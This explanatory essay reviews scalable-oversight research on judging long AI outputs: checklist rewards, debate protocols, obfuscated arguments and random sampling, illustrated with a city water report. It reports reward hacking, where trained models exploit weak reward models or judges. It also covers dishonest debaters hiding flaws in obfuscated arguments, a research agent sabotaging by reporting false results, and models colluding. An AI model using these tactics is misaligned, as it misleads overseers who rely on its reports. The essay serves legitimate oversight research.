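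In each round of training, the model wrote 32 answers to the same request. A fixed verifier, Qwen3-8B, gave each checklist item 1 point if the answer fully met it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. The reward was the average of the mean item score and a score for length. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the 32. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on an overall quality rating from the same verifier.

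The table shows scores out of 100 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks marked by a specially trained judge model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to imitate long texts | Overall quality reward | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.6 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 72.4 | not tested | 79.7 | 82.6 |

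Another test, Arena-Write, used a judge model to compare the answers with those of six other systems. The 7-billion-parameter model won 58% of comparisons after checklist training and 44% after training on overall quality. Human evaluators also preferred the checklist-trained version of Qwen3-4B to the other two.

WritingBench also scores each answer against criteria written for that task, so checklist training may suit it particularly well. The human comparison is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond this benchmark.

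The checklist also made smaller judges more useful. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 71.3 when Qwen3-4B checked the items, compared with 61.3 when the larger Qwen3-8B gave overall ratings. Qwen3-4B improved to 81.8 when it checked its own answers. These results support dividing a judgement into narrower questions, but they do not test a judge that can read only short pieces, because the judge received the whole answer for every item.

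This training worked even though Goldstein and colleagues found that judges given whole documents accepted most of the bad passages. A reward only has to rank the better answers higher more often than not. The model wrote about 410,000 answers over 200 training steps, with 64 requests per step and 32 answers per request, and random errors largely average out over that many. Averaging doesn't help an official deciding whether to approve one report, because a single missed flaw can be enough to make the decision wrong.

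Systematic errors do not average out. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned an Atari game from a fixed reward model. The reward model's predicted score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They recommend collecting new human feedback throughout training to correct such mistakes.

The checklists also leave most of the detail unjudged. They have 5.5 items for 2,269 words, or about one per 410 words, so a wrong figure in the middle of a paragraph will often not affect the reward. The length score is lenient too. If an answer's length differs from the target by a fraction δ of more than 0.2, the score is exp(−0.5(δ − 0.2)). An answer half as long as requested still earns 0.86 out of 1, and an empty answer earns 0.67.

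Chen and colleagues average the checklist item scores, so high scores on other items can make up for a fatal failure, as in PaperBench's rubric tree. Yan and Lipton's weight is meant to prevent this. To use it with a checklist, someone would have to flag the items that other parts of the text depend on.

OpenAI's book project is closer to the official's situation because its labelers judged only short texts. But the reward for each step had no equivalent of κ, so we can't tell from the project whether heavily rewarding steps for preserving what later steps need would have kept errors from accumulating.

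## Debates that narrow to one disputed detail

A full check of the water report takes 111 short readings. The official can read far less if a second model reads all 60,000 words and challenges one chapter claim, such as the cost of replacing the pipes. The model that wrote the report defends that claim with ten section claims. The second model challenges one of these, perhaps the $60 million for road closures, and the official reads that section and decides which model is right.

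*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debates of this kind. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most useful true things, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy for both models. Irving and colleagues leave the claim for experiments to test.

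### One path through the argument

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They never list all the relevant factors, such as beaches and weather. Each reply addresses the one before, and a debater who switches to a new suggestion loses.

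The possible points and replies in a debate form a huge tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their replies well, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins a game, without understanding the moves.

Irving and colleagues also consider answers too long to show to a judge, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by central banks). The debaters would write their full answers first and reveal only small parts during the debate. They must not be able to fake those parts, or the judge could not rely on them. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, Alice might claim that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob might answer that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition.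 They would continue until they disagreed about an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

A small experiment in the paper shows why the debaters should commit to their answers first. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a neural network, could not see. The honest program named the correct digit and the dishonest one named a wrong digit. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of debates. When the dishonest program did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4%. Part of this drop arose because any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest program in that version. Still, a program that has named a digit can't switch to another one that better fits the revealed pixels. Similarly, a writer with an approved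 outline can't change what chapter 4 is supposed to show unnoticed.

### Halving a computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an exact procedure for this narrowing in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Alice claims that a long computation produces a certain result and states what its memory should contain at the halfway point. Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half until a single step remains for the judge to check.

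Counting prime numbers, an example from the 2018 proposal, shows how this works. Suppose a program tests each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 and counts the primes. The correct total is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026. At any point the program stores only its position and the count so far, so she has to state the count at the halfway point, after 524,288 numbers.

The correct count there is 43,390. If Alice gives this figure, her total implies 38,636 primes in the upper half, one too many, so Bob chooses the upper half. If she says 43,391, the extra prime is in the lower half, so Bob chooses that half. Each round halves the disputed range, which contains 1,024 numbers after 10 rounds and one after 20. Alice must now claim that this number is prime when it is not, and the judge can test it.

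Two correct halves would give a correct result, so if the final result is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, whatever count Alice gives for the midpoint. Bob can always choose a half that contains an error. If the result is right, Alice can give the true count every time, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob chooses. This reverses the induction used for outlines. If true section claims guarantee a true chapter claim, then a false chapter claim must have a false section claim beneath it.

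The judge checks only one step of the computation but also has to look at all 20 of Alice's middle states. That is easy when each state is a single count. For the water report, the state halfway through would need every definition, assumption and figure that the second half relies on, and 20 such states could easily exceed the official's limit of 2,000 words.

### What doubly-efficient debate guarantees

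The 2018 proposal assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate with a fast judge can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Real models have limited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more than it has.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to win with limited computing power, even if the dishonest one has no limit. Their main guarantee covers any computation that consults human judgement and whose length grows only polynomially with the size of its input. When human judgement gives consistent answers, the honest debater always wins, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the computation. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to run the computation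 once.

In one example of debate, a person checks a contract by reading only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. Every passage still has to be right, because tiny mistakes can be expensive. A misplaced comma reportedly cost the US government $38.4 million. For a 4,000-page contract, one debater, Alice, could go through it clause by clause and record how a careful lawyer would answer each question about it. The other debater, Bob, would name one answer he disputes, and a lawyer would read only the passages needed to settle it. This works only if those passages are short. If the meaning of a clause depends on 50 pages of definitions, the lawyer has to read all 50.

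The guarantee applies only to arguments that a person could have checked by reading every step, so Alice has to write out the full argument, which may be much longer than the contract itself. People read less, but the models must still do all the writing and checking. They must also predict human judgements accurately, because Alice has to fill in thousands of answers that no lawyer has given. In the proposed setup, people judge the debates only during training. After that, the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob finds a flaw.

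People do not always agree, so the paper also covers judgements that vary at random. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* limits how much small changes in the probabilities of individual judgements can change the probability of the final answer. With *K* = 1, a shift of one percentage point in the judgements moves the final answer by less than one point. Even then, the published protocol compares Alice's estimate with the raters' to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. The theorem guarantees that this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation,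 but no city could afford that many ratings. Better constants might reduce the number a great deal.

### Pointing straight to the error

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right answer whenever one debater plays honestly and well. The debate itself can be any length.

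A circuit of gates can represent a computation, with each gate combining two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose Alice claims that the whole circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

In the depth protocol, the debaters walk down through the circuit, which for simplicity has alternating levels of AND and OR gates. If an AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so Alice points to that input. It comes from an OR gate, which Bob says outputs 1, so he points to an input of that gate that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it is 0. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, plus the final input bit, so the maximum number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus 1. For a balanced circuit of about a million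 gates, which has 20 levels, the maximum is 21 bits. If the million gates form a single chain, the maximum is over a million bits.

The cross-examination protocol avoids this problem. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if Alice has written 1 there, since that contradicts her own claim. The judge reads the location Bob gives, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of

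log₂(size) + 1 + 2 = log₂(size) + 3 bits,

where size is the number of gates. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, even if the gates form a single chain.

One located error is enough because a false result always leaves a visible contradiction somewhere. If the circuit really outputs 1 but Alice writes 0, at least one gate has a wrong value. Bob points to the first such gate, going from the inputs towards the output. The values that feed into this gate are correct, so its wrong value contradicts them, and the judge can see this by checking three bits. If the circuit really outputs 0 and Alice writes every value correctly, each gate agrees with its inputs and Bob has no error to point to.

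The paper's main theorem extends this result to essentially every problem that debate can settle with a fast judge. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But that is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every input bit, and the upper bound can be several times higher. If the judge's original check required a circuit with *n*³ gates for an input of *n* = 2²⁰ bits, the judge would read up to 63 bits during cross-examination, which is still very few.

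Most of the 23 bits specify where the disputed detail is, and the judge makes only one simple judgement. In the water report, seven bits can identify any one of the 111 checks. The official would then read at most 660 words, instead of the 1,800 needed to follow a path from the top.

The short reading makes the writer's task harder. Alice loses if any one of her million values contradicts its inputs, even if the mistake does not affect the output. A computer can get a million gates right, but a sound 60,000-word report may still contain a wrong street name. The official would probably want to reject the report only if an error undermines the claim above it, and checking that would require reading some of the path.

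A similar difficulty arises when a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one may not refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

### What the protocols assume

In the 2026 paper, everyone knows the circuit, so nobody can dispute which gates affect the output. A report's outline is the nearest equivalent, but it may be incomplete. An opponent who objects that chapter 4 leaves out interest would have to challenge the decomposition, because no single figure is wrong.

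The opponent must also be able to find the error. The 2026 paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. Some arguments, known as obfuscated arguments, may contain flaws that no participant can feasibly locate. A bad report can also be approved because someone misses an ordinary error. If the opponent finds the report's only flaw 80% of the time, and the official recognizes it 90% of the time once it is pointed out, the report still has a 28% chance of approval.

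The last question must also have an answer so clear that nobody can talk a judge out of it, such as the value of 1 AND 0. An estimate for road closures is less clear, and a persuasive model might talk an official into accepting a poor one.

### Experiments with weak judges

Many early experiments used the QuALITY stories, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had stronger models debate questions about stories that the weaker judge could not see. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer from these results that some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving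 evidence rather than from better checking.

The official can't see most of the report either, so a large part of what they need is help retrieving evidence. A single adviser can do this badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in earlier consultancies between people to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other tests of oversight: the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it supervised. Success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

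Elasky and colleagues tested a simple form of debate on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score over consultancy.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
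| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check it. The judge verified the answer for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in 31% under debate, because it tended to summarize what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

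A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This resembles cross-examination, where one debater points to a detail once and the judge checks it. This result is weak evidence against longer debates, because the judge could already see the whole answer and had little need for the debaters to narrow the search.

A debate can also provide the reward for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticize solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it,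 while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues note that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. Explaining why two distant sections of a report conflict could easily take more than 150 words.

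Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy produced no improvement. With only two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing, and an official could hardly rely on it to approve a report. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

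Among model judges with no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that most deliberately narrows a dispute. Two models work together to find the crux of their disagreement, the particular premise or step on which they differ, and either model can then change its answer. On difficult exam-style questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. Much of this gain may come from the models reaching agreement, which leaves the judge with less to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, so the method offers little protection against a model that is trying to mislead the judge.

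None of these experiments asked a judge to rule on an output too long to read. The experiments with hidden stories come closest, but there the long text was the source, and the output was a short answer to a question about it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read a whole debate in a few minutes. Kenton and colleagues name summaries of long documents and of coding agents' logs among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, but they tested only mathematics. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also lists as an open problem whether debates between real models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

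## Flaws that neither debater can locate

A debate can narrow to one disputed detail only if the critic knows which part of the argument to dispute. When Alice and Bob debated the number of primes, Bob could work out the true count at each midpoint. But a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't tell which one is false, even though they know one must be.

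### Physics debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes running into this problem. In their experiments, two people debated a physics question, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning, but each had missed at least one easy physics question, so the debates were about problems they could not easily solve themselves.

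At first the dishonest debaters used simpler tricks, which the researchers changed the rules to stop. Some made claims that were each true but misleading together, so a new rule added a decomposition check, letting opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others changed the meaning of a word partway through the debate. To prevent this, an opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the original statement. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

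To build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these claims in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a claim *A* that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts both *A* and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, her first assertion is wrong. If *A* is true, her second is wrong, because a true claim can't imply a false one. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and nobody knows which. She can split each assertion again with a new 50% claim, which leaves four subclaims, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 subclaims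 is false.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the opponent could reliably tell, they could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

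The honest debater argues that, according to the test, the number has factors, and that a proof shows the test is always right. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of that proof must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then has two long arguments and two vague objections. Every step the judge examines in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

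Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. The honest debater had no such explanation for the physics arguments, and honest arguments could look just as fragile as dishonest ones. With less than half of each written out, two honest arguments already had about 30 subquestions apiece. The largest disagreement over a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

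### Valid splits and plausible details

Obfuscated arguments defeat checking from structure down to detail because they can pass almost every check. In the logic example, each pair of subclaims implies the claim above it, so every decomposition check passes, as do 1,023 of the 1,024 content checks. If the top claim is false, there must be a false claim at the bottom, but a single path chosen at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

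Suppose the model that wrote the water report and the model that challenges it have both learned from thousands of city projects that an estimate like $210 million is almost always too low. The writer splits its estimate into 1,000 estimates for individual streets. If the shortfall comes from an old tunnel under one street, neither model can identify that street. The challenger's judgment that the total is too low is reliable, but it is based on a pattern across many projects and doesn't show which line of the report is wrong.

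The official can't solve this by shifting the burden of proof. If a critic can win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, any critic can defeat any long report. If the critic has to find the mistake, the official will accept the obfuscated report. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only when random checking would expose a flaw. That requires either an argument short enough to search or one whose conclusion stays correct unless the argument has many flaws.

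Doubly-efficient debate takes the first route, since it makes Alice write out the full argument. A newer protocol takes the second.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic only has to give sensible probabilities. In the version they revised in July 2026, it works as follows:

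1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also proposes subclaims that would settle the question under an agreed rule.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
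4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these marks into an answer to the question. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability looks most wrong. It becomes the next question, and the process repeats from step 2.
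6. At the lowest level a person judges the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

In every round after the opening, Alice's reward is

*w* · *s* · (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *v* is 1 if the draw or the person says yes and 0 otherwise. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight *w* is 1 for the person's judgement and shrinks by a factor of ρ for each level above it, where ρ measures how sensitive the rule is to mistakes about the subclaims.

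Suppose Alice correctly claims that the pipes under the city centre will fail within ten years. She offers three engineering surveys, all of which support the claim, and a rule that at least two must support it. For this rule ρ is 1.5, so the opening reward is 1/1.5², or 0.44, and the weight for comparing Bob's estimates is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The table shows what Alice can expect if Bob is honest, and if he understates the claim's probability as 40%.

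| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Comparison of his estimates | Person's judgement | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and for each survey | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the claim, then 100% for each survey | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the claim, then 60% for each survey | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

If Bob tells the truth about the surveys, his estimates contradict each other. If he keeps his estimates consistent, as in the last row, he has to understate the surveys too, and the official catches him after reading one survey. Either way, he does worse than if he had been honest.

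Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the flaw. Alice gains nothing on average in the early rounds, because if she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten.

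Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to a pull request too large for a person to review. In an ordinary debate, the reviewing model might narrow its objection to a question a person can quickly look up, such as which version of a library the company is running. But this works only if the reviewing model can find a bug. In prover-estimator debate, it can estimate from the structure of the code where bugs are likely, and the coding model has to supply enough tests to show together that the code works, even if each test proves little alone. If the code has a bug that neither model can find, the reviewing model gives low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the coding model can't show which of those probabilities is too low.

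### The guarantees and their cost

The completeness theorem covers questions where Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up and her way of splitting claims is stable. On these questions, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. This bound is 0.44 in the example, and it holds however much computing power Bob has.

The soundness theorem limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy of hers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward to at most what a fully honest prover could earn multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. If she is right on 70% of questions, she earns at most about 70% of the honest prover's reward. This holds even when her arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

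Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the two results to show that Alice's error rate can be as low as desired if training converges and she can provide stable, answerable arguments on nearly all questions. Bob also has to learn a near-best response to Alice's current strategy before she changes it. Pushing her error rate below 5%, for example, requires a margin η of 0.01/ρ^(*d*+1).

The cost could be enormous. The theorem limits the size of Bob's computation to a constant times

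*q* · 2³*ᵠ* · *n* · *d*²/η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question. The exponent is 3*q*, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With two subclaims, *q* · 2³*ᵠ* is 128. With ten, as in each chapter of the water report, it is about 10.7 billion. For an error rate below 5%, with ρ at 4 and two rounds of splitting, 1/η² adds another factor of about 41 million. Each step of Bob's computation may also need to consult Alice's model. These are upper bounds, so a trained Bob might need far less.

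The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Ordinary training would therefore have to find him another way, and the paper reports no experiments testing whether it can.

The guarantees also concern averages over many questions, so the payoff from one debate won't tell the official whether to approve this particular report.

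### Stability

A rule for combining subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of a wrong answer is at most ε for each subclaim, it is at most ρε for the main claim. When ρ is small, modest mistakes about the subclaims can't make the answer to the main claim much less reliable.

Suppose a claim rests on 20 true subclaims, and Bob's probability estimates for them are independent. If the claim needs all 20, lowering each estimate from 99% to 95% lowers the claim's probability from 82% (0.99²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). If the claim needs any 11 of the 20, the same change hardly affects its probability, because even at 95% the chance that fewer than 11 hold is about 1 in 90 million.

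Stability also has to hold when the mistakes are not independent. A claim that needs all 20 subclaims fails most often when the mistakes never overlap, because each one then ruins the claim on a different occasion. A claim that needs any 11 of them fails most often when ten subclaims fail together.

| Probability of each subclaim | Needs all 20, independent | Needs all 20, worst case | Needs any 11, independent | Needs any 11, worst case |
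|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 80% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% | almost 100% | 90% |

In the worst cases, ρ = 20 for the first rule and ρ = 2 for the second, so an honest Alice can win with the second kind of argument at a much lower ρ.

An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one survey is right given the results of the others. The revised definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each survey is right. The revised paper's last three authors found and fixed the error.

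Alice loses on average whenever she uses an unstable argument, even a correct one. If she can find a stable argument, training should teach her to use it. But if every argument she can produce is unstable, the protocol rejects her correct answer, even though both debaters may know it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

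The water report has the unstable form. Its recommendation needs all ten chapter claims, and each chapter claim needs all ten of its section claims, so ρ is 10 at both levels. Mathematical proofs usually have the same form, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That division would suit a report that combines exact calculations with a review of engineering studies.

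In practice, most arguments probably have at least one unstable step. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of spelling out what a question means before presenting the evidence. If the writer mistakenly takes "replace the pipes" to include the private pipes that lead to each house, the total will be wrong no matter how many good cost studies support it. One of the agenda's questions is whether something like error correction, which lets computers work reliably with unreliable parts, could make unstable arguments stable.

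### A simpler protocol for the same problems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles stable arguments without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random and continues from there. He uses the structure of the argument to calculate how often to pick each one, so he doesn't need to know which are false.

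Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 sound studies support a method of lining old pipes, and that a majority is enough. If fewer than half actually do, then at most 49 support it, and at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a lie by checking one claim at random. If Alice had said that only 50 studies supported the method, a single lie could have produced her majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 claims to find it. He could win instead by pointing out that one lie would be enough to overturn her argument.

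At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing to follow a false claim, so over *d* levels he catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. If ρ is 4 and there are two levels, that probability is at least 1/16 per debate, and 72 debates would catch a wrong answer at least 99% of the time. A person would make at most 72 judgements, even though splitting each claim into 99 subclaims at both levels gives 9,801 claims at the bottom.

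For the water report, with ρ at 10 and two levels, the same calculation gives only a 1/100 chance per debate of catching a single flaw. The official might need 459 debates to be 99% sure of catching it, when the report has only 100 sections to read.

Unlike the theorems for prover-estimator debate, this guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. To catch wrong answers reliably, Bob and the judge together need a number of verdicts proportional to ρ*ᵈ*. To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use something besides verdicts, perhaps knowledge of how people reach them.

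### Dependent evidence and shared mistakes

Stability makes it attractive to support a claim with many pieces of evidence, but a model can easily make one piece look like many. Suppose the water report cites 12 consultants who all say that the pipes are failing, and all 12 copied the result of one pressure test. The subclaim that each consultant reached this conclusion is true. A majority rule passes and looks very stable, yet a single faulty gauge could make all 12 wrong. Someone has to challenge the rule that counts the consultants as 12 separate pieces of evidence, because checking more of their reports wouldn't help.

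UK AISI lists this as an open problem. The revised definition of stability allows for correlated errors in the estimates, but it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the main claim. Determining whether evidence is independent may require tracing every source to its origin, which could be a long investigation.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what else would have to be true before a company could rely on such a protocol. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. They wrote it before the stability theorem was corrected, but had already left the space for evidence of stability blank. They also note that nobody knows whether practical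 algorithms can produce the debaters. UK AISI asks for protocols that work when the estimator has less computing power.

A debater can define a term such as "cost" differently in different subclaims, and a person who judges only the final subclaim never sees the definitions together. Some debate protocols penalize this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

Buhl and colleagues also worry about errors of judgement that people tend to share, because training does not average these out. If officials consistently trust cost estimates given to the nearest dollar, Alice can learn to steer debates towards such estimates, and Bob will learn to predict the officials' mistaken approval. They suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to misjudge, which would require the debaters to recognize those questions and not abuse this power.

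A few wrong verdicts from a judge can lead debaters to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn how a judge reaches verdicts while they answer a series of questions. They see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. For some problems, the best deterministic learner makes at most ten mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to 10*k*, and for other problems the 10 can be any larger constant. In ordinary online learning, where the learner does see an answer after each question, the best methods make about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The result concerns worst cases in a simplified model of debate, so it doesn't predict how many mistakes a real system would make,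 but it does mean a judge who is wrong 1% of the time may train a model that is wrong far more often.

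## Random checks on a single model's output

If the city has only the model that wrote the water report, or suspects that a second model would cooperate with the first instead of debating it, the official can still read a few sections at random.

### What a sample can show

If a fraction *p* of the parts of an output are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If 1% of the parts are wrong, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The same 299 checks are enough for ten thousand parts or ten million, so sampling saves more work as outputs get longer.

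The water report has only 100 sections.

| Wrong sections out of 100 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 25 | 95% | 10 |

Checking a random sample of sections can show that few are wrong, but not that none are. An official who checks ten sections out of 100 and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 25 are wrong. To be as confident that none are wrong, they would have to check 95, which saves almost no work.

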